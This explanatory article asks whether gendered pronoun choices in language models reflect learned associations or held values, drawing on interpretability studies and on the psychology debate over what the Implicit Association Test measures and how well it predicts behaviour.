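# When a language model's output reflects an association rather than a value it holds

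## What is the difference between an association and a value?

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. After "The nurse said that", many models rate "she" as much more likely than "he". This output may reflect an association, which is a link that makes one concept more likely to bring another to mind or into the text, whether or not anyone accepts what the link suggests. It may instead reflect a value, which is a lasting disposition to favour some outcome or principle when making choices across different situations. Accounts differ on whether the holder must also endorse that disposition. Anyone who tests models for bias, or for alignment with what people want from them, has to tell associations from values, usually from outputs alone. Psychologists have argued over the same problem in people since the late 1990s, when the Implicit Association Test,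 a timed sorting task, came into use.

The nurse sentence comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which studied GPT-2, an early family of models from OpenAI. GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14, where 1 would mean parity. When the researchers changed "nurse" to "man", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%, a ratio of 13.1. Later models show a similar pattern. The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compares 22 of them, and almost all over-represent "she" for occupations that people stereotype as female.

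However, one pronoun is not enough to establish even an association. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for a range of occupations in several models. Most of the models give "she" for "nurse", but one also gives "she" for "accountant", "architect" and "auditor". In that model, "she" for "nurse" is weak evidence that the model links the pronoun with nurses in particular.

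### Four explanations of one pronoun

Suppose the contrast with other occupations is real. At least four things could explain it.

A language model might call a nurse "she" for several reasons. The simplest is that "nurse" and "she" often appear together in the training text. The model may also have learned that most nurses in the United States are women, or that people hold a stereotype about nurses. The prompt may also call for a role. A model that continues a hospital romance from the 1950s should write what its narrator would write. Finally, the pronoun could express a value, such as a preference that women rather than men do this work. These explanations can overlap, since a model could learn facts about nurses through word co-occurrence, but they predict different outputs when a tester changes the prompt.

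| Explanation | If the wording changes | If the role changes | If the stakes change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | The pronoun shifts with nearby words, even where the meaning stays the same | It shifts only as far as the new role brings in words with other statistics | No effect beyond that of the added words |
| Knowledge of a fact or norm | It survives paraphrase but yields to stated facts about this nurse | The knowledge stays; the role may affect whether the model voices it | More caution where a wrong guess would do harm |
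| A role the prompt calls for | It is stable while the role is stable | It changes with the character | It follows what the character would do |
| A value | It survives paraphrase, and related choices point the same way | The preference persists wherever the role leaves room for choice | The preference still guides choices, at some cost to other goals |

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes some of these changes in stories that a model continued from the words "the nurse and his partner". Most continuations kept the nurse male, but a minority made the nurse a woman. In one wedding scene, the nurse becomes Sarah, who works double shifts, and "his" refers to a new character called Marcus. A model that relied only on knowledge would have kept the nurse male, as the prompt stated. Co-occurrence fits the error better than knowledge does, although the majority of continuations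 show that the model does use the wording it receives.

A change of medium can even reverse the default. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports on four models that answer questions about images. When a picture left a hairdresser's gender unclear, the models labelled the hairdresser male 88–97% of the time, though women make up 92% of hairdressers in US labour statistics. The comparison is loose because these are different models from the ones above, but it is some evidence against treating a model's choice of pronoun in one kind of task as a general view about who belongs in which job.

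### How training produces associations, and what later training changes

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) divides the training of a chatbot into two phases. In the first, developers feed the model the beginning of an existing text, the model assigns probabilities to the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model assigns higher probabilities to words that often follow "nurse" in the training text. The procedure doesn't distinguish true regularities from prejudices that many writers share. This phase produces a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

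Two studies tie the nurse pattern to this phase. Vig and colleagues ran their test on an untrained small GPT-2 with random parameters. Swapping in a gendered word had an effect of 0.12 on their scale, compared with 112 in the trained version. For *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues counted gendered words in sentences that mention any of 220 occupations in Dolma, the open training corpus of OLMo. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. The base model's output followed these proportions closely and slightly exaggerated them.

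The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example answers, and people or other AI systems rate its responses so that training can favour the better ones. This can change what a model writes about nurses while leaving much of the earlier pattern in place. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed OLMo 3 from the base model through three stages of post-training, asking at each stage for short narratives about a worker of unstated gender in one of 15 occupations. The odds of a female character rose to 2.31, then 2.77, then 3.14 times those of the base model, but the ordering of occupations persisted. Across all stages together, the odds were 7.40 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

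The base model needed a differently phrased prompt, so some of the first jump may come from the phrasing. Word counts do not explain the rise. In the examples used for the first stage of post-training, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. Co-occurrence is therefore a good explanation of where the stereotype came from, but not of how post-training changed it.

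An experiment on the internals of a deployed assistant suggests how an old association can persist in a model that gives a balanced answer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. It offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". The researchers then amplified an internal feature (a pattern of activity that they linked to awareness of gender bias) to five times its usual maximum. The model wrote that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun and called this an example of a gender stereotype. Amplification this strong takes the model outside normal operation, but the output contains both the association and the norm against relying on it, as the knowledge explanation would predict.

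### Two accounts of what holding an attitude is

Whether any of this could count as a value depends on what it means to hold an attitude. Philosophers have worked on that question mainly for belief, and much of what they say applies to values too.

On the representational account, a believer has a representation of the believed content stored in the mind, which helps to cause behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this account. The representation must also play the right role, which includes being available for inference and for working out how to reach a goal. By extension, a value would be a stored state that marks some outcome as better and steers choices towards it.

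On the dispositional account, to hold an attitude is to fit a broad pattern of acting and reacting, regardless of the underlying mechanism. The encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, defends a version of this account and compares believing to having a personality trait, which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree.

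The two accounts differ on mixed cases. Schwitzgebel describes an "implicit sexist" who says with complete sincerity that men and women are intellectually equal, yet is surprised when a woman makes an intelligent remark. A representationalist will tend to say that he stores two contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel says the man is in between, because he fits part of the pattern of an egalitarian and part of another pattern. An assistant that tells users that nursing suits anyone, and then writes every nurse as a woman, can be described in the same two ways.

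Neither account requires a claim about consciousness. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to feel, such as feeling surprised, but traditional dispositional accounts rest on behaviour, and the representational account rests on what a state does. Zare (2026) makes the same distinction for emotions in language models in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, where evidence about the causal role of an internal state does not settle whether being in that state feels like anything.

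Goldstein and Levinstein apply both traditions to language models. They ask whether models have a folk psychology, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions people use to explain one another. They think the evidence for internal representations is strong. One example is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and when they edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

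Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have stable dispositions to act. Their main worry is that a small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They consider two replies, that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own goals, or that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce all the variety. Models that carry out long software tasks strengthen the case for goals, but those goals come from the user's prompt and may lapse when the session ends. This leaves a serious gap in the case for values, because a value by definition guides choices across situations.

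*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on some dispositional theories, language agents can have beliefs and desires. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified beliefs or intentions, and would use such words only for carefully specified functional roles. Researchers can still test for values under that restriction, provided they say which role they mean.

Finding an internal cause of the stereotyped output in the nurse sentence doesn't show whether the output reflects a value or an association. In related sentences about pairs of occupations, Vig and colleagues found that 10 of the 144 attention heads (components that pass information between words) in a small GPT-2 could account for as much of the gender effect as all 144. So identifiable internal states cause the stereotyped output, but a state that merely carried the information that nurses are usually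 women would cause it too.

### Three marks of a held value

Under both accounts, a tester can collect evidence of whether a value is held. A held value should produce the same preference when the wording or the situation changes. Its holder may also endorse the response, accepting it as right or as its own after considering it. The value should also influence conduct, including in tasks where nobody has asked about it.

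None of these is sufficient by definition. An association that pervades the training text will also be consistent. Post-training rewards approved answers, so a model can learn to assent to a principle that has little effect on anything else it does, and theories of endorsement differ on what it requires beyond assent. Associations also affect conduct, so conduct is not decisive either. In *ProText* (2026), models given texts with no gendered pronouns introduced "she" where the text said "nurse" and "he" where it said "doctor". This changes a document someone may use, but gives no sign that the model prefers female nurses. Studies of people summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* similarly found that awareness of a stereotype can affect judgement and behaviour relatively independently of the attitudes a person reports.

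As Zare explains, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that a model's internal state represents a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing output. They criticize existing methods for pursuing one standard in isolation. For example, a detector trained only for accuracy cannot distinguish truth from another property that happens to accompany it in the test data. A test for values that relies on a single standard has the same weakness.

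### Reliability and validity

In psychology, a test is reliable if it gives similar results when someone repeats it under conditions that should not matter. Thaler and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model samples its words. The base model's gender proportions barely changed, but those of the post-trained versions depended on the settings, so a single run would be a less reliable measure of the post-trained versions.

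Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and even a reliable test can lack it. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a questionnaire that asks people how important power is to them. If a value is a matter of how someone lives, the questionnaire may record only what people say about themselves.

Convergent validity is agreement between a test and other measures of the same thing. Vig and colleagues compared the strength of GPT-2's gender effect for each profession with crowdsourced ratings of how gendered the profession is, and found correlations between 0.35 and 0.45. This moderate agreement suggests that the test picks up a stereotype people recognise. It doesn't show that the model holds the stereotype as a value, because the ratings measure how gendered a profession seems, not what anyone favours.

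Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. Many early bias scores came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. Thaler and colleagues caution that these scores may not correlate strongly with what a model does in practical tasks, so a low score does not guarantee that a system will treat job applicants alike when it screens them.

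## Does the Implicit Association Test measure a person's attitude or the surrounding culture?

Researchers have questioned what the Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures almost since it was introduced. *Measuring individual differences in implicit cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test to compare how strongly people associate two categories with an attribute such as "pleasant". Its premise was that people sort items faster when closely associated categories, such as flowers and pleasant things, share a response key. Many psychologists took the score as a measure of attitudes, including those people would not admit to. Critics replied that a person may be quick to pair a group with unpleasant words only because they know how their society talks about that group.

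### How the test works

A participant sorts words or pictures, shown one at a time, by pressing one of two keys. When items from four categories appear, each key serves for two of them. The original test had five stages, and later versions usually have seven blocks. The table shows the seven-block layout for flowers and insects, with the trial numbers that Nosek and Hansen (2008) used for other topics in *The associations in our heads belong to us*.

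| Block | One key | The other key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | 20 |
| 2 | Flowers | Insects | 20 |
| 3 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 4 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words | 40 |
| 5 | Insects | Flowers | 20 or 40 |
| 6 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 7 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words | 40 |

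Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. The score comes from comparing blocks 3 and 4 with blocks 6 and 7. After a mistake, a red X appears and the participant must press the correct key before continuing. Half the participants usually get the two pairings in the opposite order, because people tend to show a smaller preference when the harder pairing comes first.

The usual score, called D, comes from a method that Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji proposed in 2003. In its simplest form:

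D = (mean time in one pairing − mean time in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the trials in both pairings

Suppose a participant takes 850 milliseconds (ms) on average when insects share a key with pleasant words, and 700 ms when flowers do. If the standard deviation of all their response times is 250 ms, D is (850 − 700) ÷ 250 = 0.6. Someone with the same 150 ms gap but a standard deviation of 500 ms would score 0.3, so people whose times vary more need a larger gap to get the same score. D stays between −2 and 2 because a larger gap also increases the standard deviation. In the full method, researchers drop trials longer than ten seconds, exclude people who answer implausibly fast on more than a tenth of trials, add a penalty for errors, and average the D from the short blocks with the D from the long ones.

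The score is always relative. A D of 0.6 in this example means that the participant pairs flowers with "pleasant" more easily than insects. The participant might love flowers, or might be indifferent to them and dislike insects.

### Scores that follow the environment

In *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, Karpinski and Hilton (2001) proposed the environmental association model, in which IAT scores reflect the associations a person has encountered in their environment, whether or not the person endorses them. On this view, an American who sorts faster when Black names share a key with unpleasant words may simply have encountered more negative than positive associations with Black people.

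The original data already contained hints of this. Across 16 comparisons, IAT scores and self-reported attitudes had an average correlation of only 0.25, and just two of the correlations were statistically significant. Korean and Japanese American participants who were more immersed in Asian culture also showed a stronger preference for their own group's names. Immersion exposes people to more of a culture's associations, but it may also go with greater liking for the group, so this pattern is equally consistent with the IAT measuring an attitude.

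Karpinski and Hilton began with a topic on which people have little reason to hide their views. Two samples of students, 42 and 28 after exclusions, took a flower–insect IAT and then rated flowers and insects directly. Average results on both measures favoured flowers, by about 170 ms on the IAT. But students with higher IAT scores did not tend to report stronger preferences for flowers. Correlations between the IAT and the direct ratings ranged from −0.31 to −0.02, although two kinds of direct rating correlated well with each other.

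Karpinski and Hilton then tested attitudes towards apples and candy bars, where preferences are more evenly divided. Over 90% of the 81 students had an IAT score that favoured apples. Among the 40 who also gave ratings, a third preferred apples, a third preferred candy bars and the rest liked them equally. At the end, everyone could take either an apple or a small Snickers bar, and slightly under half took the apple. The ratings predicted these choices and the IAT scores did not. Karpinski and Hilton suggested that people hear almost nothing bad about apples but hear warnings about fat and tooth decay from candy bars.

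In their last study, they tried to change the environment. Fifty students took an IAT that compared youth with the elderly, and then read 200 word pairs in what they believed was a memory task. One group saw "elderly" with words such as "cheer" and "love", and "youth" with words such as "filth" and "murder". The other group saw the reverse. When the students took the IAT again, the preference for youth had shrunk in the group that had seen "elderly" with pleasant words. It did not change in the other group, perhaps because it was already near its ceiling. Attitudes on three explicit measures did not differ between the groups.

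This is the most direct evidence for the model, but it is fragile. The difference in how the two groups changed was significant with one way of scoring the IAT (p = .035) but only marginal with two others. The students filled in the explicit measures only once, after the word pairs, and a comparison of the second IAT alone gave p = .121. Karpinski and Hilton point out that the effect on the IAT was still much larger than any effect on the explicit measures. However, the word pairs used the same ten pleasant and unpleasant words as the IAT, so the students may have become quicker with those combinations without any broader change in how they associated age with good and bad.

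Even if this result were robust, it would show only that exposure can change an IAT score. It would not settle whether the test measures a person's attitude or the surrounding culture, because attitudes also come from exposure. A defender of the test could say that the word pairs had begun to change an implicit attitude.

Arkes and Tetlock (2004) took the same side in the case of race. Nosek and Hansen count them among those who think that cultural knowledge contaminates the IAT, with racial attitudes as a prime example, and that social scientists vastly overestimate prejudice. If knowing a stereotype is enough to produce a score, then someone who rejects the stereotype could score the same as someone who believes it, and the score would be poor grounds for calling either of them prejudiced. The argument depends on whether this knowledge drives people's scores, which is not established by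 the fact that almost everyone knows the common stereotypes.

### Extrapersonal associations

Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, made the objection more precise. They define an attitude as an association in memory between an object and a person's own overall evaluation of it. An extrapersonal association is information in memory that does not contribute to that evaluation. Someone with a severe peanut allergy may gag at the sight of peanuts and still remember that George Washington Carver found hundreds of uses for them. When the IAT assigns "peanuts" and "pleasant" to the same key, this fact makes the pairing easier to remember, and the person appears fonder of peanuts than they are.

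Karpinski and Hilton contrasted exposure with endorsement. Olson and Fazio draw a different distinction, since they allow that people can have attitudes they never agreed to and would disown on reflection. In their sense, a White person who reacts negatively to Black people and tries to correct for the reaction still has a negative attitude. An IAT score could therefore reflect what someone knows, how they react or what they accept, and removing the influence of knowledge would not make the test a measure of endorsement.

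They had reasons to doubt the standard test. About 80% of White participants showed some negativity towards Black people on the IAT, compared with about 50% on priming measures, which time people's reactions to words that follow a brief image or name. Black participants did not favour their own group on the IAT, though they did on other implicit and explicit measures. We would expect both patterns if knowledge of negative portrayals affects the score. But Black people who grow up among such portrayals might also absorb some of the negativity, in which case the IAT would be measuring an attitude correctly.

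Olson and Fazio thought the standard test leads people to draw on general knowledge. The label "pleasant" and the red X after a mistake both suggest that there is a correct answer for everyone. In their personalised IAT, they changed the labels to "I like" and "I don't like" and removed the error feedback. In two of their four experiments, they also replaced words like "love" and "murder" with things people disagree about, such as coffee and football.

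The table gives their results as D scores, which they calculated without an error penalty. Positive scores favour White people, apples or Al Gore. The last column gives the correlation between the IAT and a combined measure of self-reported attitudes.

| Topic | Participants | Mean D, standard → personalised | Correlation with self-report, standard → personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White names | 73 | 0.48 → 0.36 | Not measured |
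| Black and White names, same words in both versions | 109 | 0.51 → 0.46 | Not measured |
| Apples and candy bars | 59 | 0.17 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.67 |
| George W. Bush and Al Gore | 47 | 0.07 → −0.04 | 0.56 → 0.78 |

The drop in racial bias was modest. In the second experiment it was statistically significant with the older scoring method but not with D. Most of the preference for White names remained in the personalised version. So either the new labels remove only part of the influence of cultural knowledge, or most of the standard score didn't come from cultural knowledge in the first place.

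The correlations changed more, especially for food. One could object that a test with the labels "I like" and "I don't like" is close to a self-report, so it should be expected to agree with one. Olson and Fazio answer that their personalised test also correlated more strongly with reports of past eating and with party affiliation, which people are unlikely to adjust to match an IAT they have just taken. For party affiliation, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.71. This addresses the worry that people adjusted their reports to fit the test, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that they brought their considered opinions into the test, since those opinions would also correlate with party affiliation.

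### Information from a source that nobody trusts

Extrapersonal associations were only inferred in these experiments, so Han, Olson and Fazio (2006) created them in the laboratory for *The influence of experimentally created extrapersonal associations on the Implicit Association Test*. Students read cards about two obscure Pokémon characters, and the cards made Shelder clearly better than Metapod. All but one of the students in the two experiments preferred Shelder. The students then watched about 35 seconds of video in which two ten-year-old boys said which character they preferred, without much justification. Some students saw the boys choose Shelder, and others saw them choose Metapod.

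Students who saw the boys choose Metapod rated them as less rational and sensible than other children of their age. At the end of the first experiment, 92% of the students took a Shelder card home, with no difference between the groups. Yet the video affected scores on the standard IAT. The mean D in favour of Shelder was 0.21 when the boys had agreed with the student and 0.10 when they had disagreed. The size of this effect did not depend on what the student thought of the boys.

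The same students completed a priming measure, in which a character's name flashed up for 28 ms, too briefly to read consciously, before the student judged an adjective as good or bad. This measure detected the preference for Shelder but showed no effect of the video. In the second experiment, Han and colleagues gave 188 students either the standard or the personalised IAT. This time both versions kept the error feedback, so only the labels differed. In the standard version, D again fell, from 0.27 to 0.10. In the personalised version, it was 0.20 after the boys agreed and 0.22 after they disagreed.

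The result for the standard IAT appeared twice and is hard to dismiss. A remark that people heard, judged foolish and ignored in their choices still changed their scores. The contrast with priming is less certain. The priming effects were only 3 and 14 ms, so a reduction would be hard to detect, and a direct comparison of the two measures fell just short of significance. No group took the IAT without seeing a video, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the boys who disagreed and how much from the boys who agreed.

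Han and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a rival interpretation, in which the boys really did change the students' implicit attitudes and only the standard IAT could detect the change. But they object that such an attitude would change whenever anyone voiced a contrary opinion, without affecting choices, explicit ratings, priming or the personalised IAT. They argue that the claim that people have an implicit attitude of this kind would be impossible to falsify.

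### The reply that associations belong to whoever has them

Nosek and Hansen defend something close to this rival interpretation. In their view, people can tell their own opinions from other people's by deliberately labelling a thought as "not mine", but associations are stored in memory without that label. Any association can become active and affect what a person notices, judges or does, depending on how recent, frequent or relevant it is. They consider it the person's own, wherever it came from, because it is in the person's mind and can influence them. The students in the Pokémon experiment could discount the boys' opinion when asked directly, but the video had still left them with an association.

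Nosek and Hansen also tested the claim that the IAT picks up knowledge of the culture. If it does, people who think their society strongly prefers one thing should tend to have higher IAT scores for it, even after their own reported attitudes are accounted for. The study used 158 samples with a total of 107,709 records. Most of these are test sessions rather than separate people, because volunteers could return to the project's website for new topics. Participants took the IAT and also reported how they felt about each topic and how they thought others felt, for example how warmly the average person feels towards Black and White Americans.

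In the largest study, IAT scores correlated with people's own attitudes on all 95 topics, with a median correlation of 0.36. The median correlation with perceived cultural attitudes was 0.04, and it fell to about 0.01 after accounting for people's own attitudes. In a smaller study, the race IAT scores of 142 students had a correlation of 0.31 with their own attitudes and 0.00 with their view of society's attitudes. The questions about culture were still meaningful, since people in another sample who thought that society favoured White Americans more strongly also expected employers to discriminate more (r = 0.51).

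Larger samples contradict one part of Karpinski and Hilton's case, the claim that IAT scores and explicit attitudes are independent. Nosek and Hansen repeated the comparison of apples and candy bars with 371 people and found a correlation of 0.37 between the IAT and self-reported attitudes. The earlier study had found no reliable correlation, but it had only 40 participants, and with a sample that small an estimated correlation can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction.

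The claim about culture is harder to test with correlations, which show whether people who score higher than others on one measure also score higher on another. If a culture raised everyone's score by the same amount, the average would rise but the correlations would not change. Olson and Fazio made this point about their own data. Nosek and Hansen reply that culture is not a constant, because people disagree widely about what their society thinks. In one of their samples, participants' views of the culture's attitudes on race varied more than their own attitudes did. But people can disagree about what society thinks and still have seen very similar films, news and advertising.

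Nosek and Hansen's questions also differ from the influence that the critics describe. They asked people to estimate what the average person feels, which is a considered judgement. The peanut example involves stray facts that may never enter such a judgement, and the environmental association model is about exposure. Nosek and Hansen acknowledge this gap and suggest that cultural experience may affect implicit associations in ways people can't report.

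In their data on apples and candy bars, participants thought that most people prefer candy bars but that society portrays apples more favourably. The IAT favoured apples by an average of 0.32, which matched the perceived portrayal rather than the perceived preference. Participants' own ratings also leaned slightly towards apples, so this does not show that the portrayal caused the score. But "knowledge of the culture" can include conflicting beliefs about what most people prefer and what society portrays favourably, and a measure that combines them may miss an effect of either.

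### Does the personalised test turn into a questionnaire?

The other half of the reply concerns the personalised IAT. In a companion paper, *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test increases explicit evaluation of target concepts*, Nosek and Hansen argue that the new labels lead people to do a different task. A participant who sees a picture of George Bush is supposed to sort it as "Bush". With "I like" and "I don't like" on the screen, and no red X to correct them, some people will sort it by whether they like Bush. Sorting this way reduces four categories to two, which makes the task easier when the keys match a person's opinions and produces errors when they do not.

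Nosek and Hansen tested this with 12,152 sessions on 58 topics. As they had predicted, the gap in error rates between the two pairings was larger in the personalised version. For pictures and words that stood for the topics, the gap was 6.5 percentage points in the standard version and 10.7 in the personalised one. The standard version did not have a larger gap on any topic. Errors in the personalised version also followed people's stated preferences more closely. Nosek and Hansen conclude that this explicit evaluation appears to explain why the personalised version agrees better with self-report.

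Two more of their findings count against the idea that the new labels simply remove a contaminant. The personalised version was no less related to cultural knowledge than the standard one. Each version also captured some variation in attitudes that the other missed, whereas a purified test should have kept all the information about attitudes in the original.

Explicit evaluation would also explain part of the Pokémon result. The boys did not change what students thought of Shelder, so scores on a test that drew on those considered opinions would not change either. The same explanation applies to *Detecting Attitude Change with the Implicit Association Test*, which describes two experiments in which the personalised version seemed to detect changes in personal attitudes more accurately than the standard one. A disguised questionnaire could have the same advantage whenever people can report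 the change.

However, the explanation does not fit all of Han and colleagues' findings. Their personalised version kept the error feedback, and they saw no sign that error rates depended on the labels, although with 188 students they could have missed a small difference. The video also had no effect on a subliminal priming measure, which gives people no chance to evaluate the characters deliberately. And even if the personalised test is flawed, an opinion that people dismissed still changed their scores on the standard IAT.

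Olson, Fazio and Han reply to their critics in *Conceptualizing Personal and Extrapersonal Associations*. They keep their definition and maintain that extrapersonal associations influence the traditional IAT. They define an extrapersonal association as anything available in memory that does not contribute to a person's attitude towards the object, which could include a colleague's opinion or a child's remark. A weak correlation between IAT scores and the perceived views of the average person therefore rules out only one source of these associations. But this reply makes the idea hard to test outside the laboratory, where nobody knows everything a person remembers or which memories contribute to their attitude. Olson and Fazio had conceded in 2004 that it is difficult to say whether any given piece of information has contributed to an attitude.

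The wording of the task may be part of the problem. Han, Czellar and colleagues note that researchers had paid little attention to how participants interpret ambiguous implicit measures. "Pleasant" can mean pleasant to the participant or to people in general, and two participants with the same associations could read it differently.

### What evidence could separate the two sides?

Both sides accept that culture shapes attitudes, and both think it matters whether an association influences the person. Nosek and Hansen allow that an association that affected the test but not everyday behaviour might not deserve to be called an attitude. Han and colleagues allow that extrapersonal associations can guide behaviour when people are motivated to follow a norm. The two sides disagree about quick, unguarded behaviour. Han and colleagues expect a person's own evaluation to guide it, while Nosek and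 Hansen expect that any active association may affect it.

An experiment could test this by teaching people an association from a discredited source, then having them choose privately while rushed or distracted. If the boys' remarks shifted some of those choices towards Metapod, it would be hard to call the association extrapersonal. If IAT scores changed but choices didn't, the critics would have a strong case. The students' choice of which card to take home doesn't settle the question, because they had time to think and one character was plainly better.

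Studying people whose attitudes differ from their culture's for a known reason would also help answer this question. Nosek and Hansen tried to recruit people with peanut or shellfish allergies, but found only 14. The critics would expect such people to score as more favourable to the food on a standard IAT than their reactions to it suggest.

Better measures of exposure would also help. Asking people what society thinks is a poor substitute for a record of what they have seen and heard, but no one has such a record for a human life. If a language model's training corpus is open, researchers can count how often words are paired in it, as Thaler and colleagues did with occupations and gendered words. Counting alone would not separate an association from an attitude, because exposure could produce both.

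The evidence so far suggests that IAT scores reflect both a person's attitude and the surrounding culture. Scores vary with people's own attitudes on a wide range of topics, so they do not reflect the culture alone. But they also change in response to information that people have heard and rejected, so a score on its own cannot establish that someone holds the evaluation it suggests, let alone endorses it.

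## Do implicit scores predict what people do?

If an IAT score reflects an attitude that guides someone's choices, people with higher scores should behave differently from people with lower ones. Psychologists have checked this in hundreds of studies, usually by correlating IAT scores with measures of discrimination. The average correlation is positive but small, and its size depends on which studies reviewers include. It is small partly because many people get a noticeably different score when they take the test again.

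### An unstable score limits any prediction

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. Commonly quoted values for the IAT are around 0.5. In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) found a lower average correlation, 0.35, between implicit scores before and after an experimental procedure, compared with 0.74 for explicit measures. The implicit average covers several tests, and the procedures may explain part of the gap, since they changed implicit scores more than explicit ones.

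Parts of the same IAT taken in one sitting agree with each other better than scores from different sittings do. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) fitted a distribution with a mean of about 0.71 to the published values for this internal consistency. Some of what the IAT measures therefore seems to be stable within a session but to change between sessions.

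Unreliability puts a ceiling on how well a score can predict anything:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Suppose a stable attitude has a correlation of 0.4 with how recruiters treat applicants, and the test and the measure of treatment each have a reliability of 0.5. To get the correlation researchers should expect to observe, multiply the true correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is 0.5 here. They should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.2, or 0.5 if the true correlation were perfect.

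A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that an attitude has little to do with behaviour. But anyone forecasting what a particular person will do has only the noisy score, so the observed correlation is the one that matters. The correction also requires knowing how reliable the behaviour measure is, and researchers seldom know this. Kurdi and colleagues complain that many studies used improvised behaviour measures whose reliability nobody had established.

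### Three meta-analyses

Greenwald, Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji published the first meta-analysis of the IAT and behaviour in 2009. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues reanalysed the research on race and ethnicity and added newer studies. Kurdi and colleagues then assembled a much larger collection of studies that also covered gender, age, sexuality and other group differences.

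| Meta-analysis | Studies | What counted as behaviour | Average correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and others (2009) | 122 reports on nine topics, 32 of them on race and other stigmatised groups | Judgements and behaviour that theory or the original researchers expected the score to predict | 0.24 for race |
| Oswald and colleagues | 46 reports with 86 samples | Anything that arguably measured discrimination, including response times and brain activity | 0.14 (race 0.15, ethnicity 0.12) |
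| Kurdi and colleagues | 217 reports with 36,071 participants | Any response towards a social group or its members, in 18 categories from resource allocation to academic performance | 0.10 |

The 2009 analysis was the most favourable to the test. For race, the IAT predicted behaviour about twice as well as self-report did (0.24 against 0.12). But self-report did better in seven of the nine topics, including consumer and political preferences.

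Oswald and colleagues found that the IAT predicted behaviour about as well as self-report, which had an average correlation of 0.12 with behaviour. They also calculated the IAT's correlation with six kinds of behaviour separately. It was 0.14 for interpersonal behaviour, such as choosing a partner for a task, 0.13 for both judgements about other people and political preferences, and 0.19 for response times. It was only 0.07 for subtle behaviour such as posture and facial expression, although many theorists had expected implicit bias to appear most clearly in behaviour that people do not control. The highest correlation, 0.42, was for brain activity, but it came from eight small samples, and brain activity is not itself discriminatory behaviour.

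The IAT nearly tied with self-report, but the questionnaires it was compared with were weak. Earlier meta-analyses had found correlations of about 0.25 between explicit prejudice and behaviour. In the IAT studies, researchers mostly asked about general feelings towards groups and made little effort to match their questions to the behaviour they wanted to predict.

Greenwald and Banaji also co-wrote the third meta-analysis, so hostility towards the test can't explain its lower average. Kurdi and colleagues stress how much the results vary. They expect 90% of true correlations in this field to lie between −0.14 and 0.32, so in some settings people with higher scores may discriminate slightly less. They also criticise the quality of the research, writing that many of the studies should never have been undertaken. The median sample had 40 people, whereas reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10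 requires 782.

### Why the estimates differ

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, attribute most of the gap between the race correlations of 0.24 and 0.15 to different rules for which results to include. One study, for example, used an IAT of racial preference and also collected judgements about whether a Black person was better at athletics or academic work. The 2009 team left out the correlation between the two because general liking need not predict a specific stereotype. Oswald and colleagues included it because the judgement arguably measured discrimination.

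The average correlation depends heavily on the inclusion rule. One hundred correlations that appeared identically in both meta-analyses averaged 0.26, while another 52 that met only the broader rule averaged 0.03. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 rules to the race data that Oswald and colleagues collected, the average rose to 0.20.

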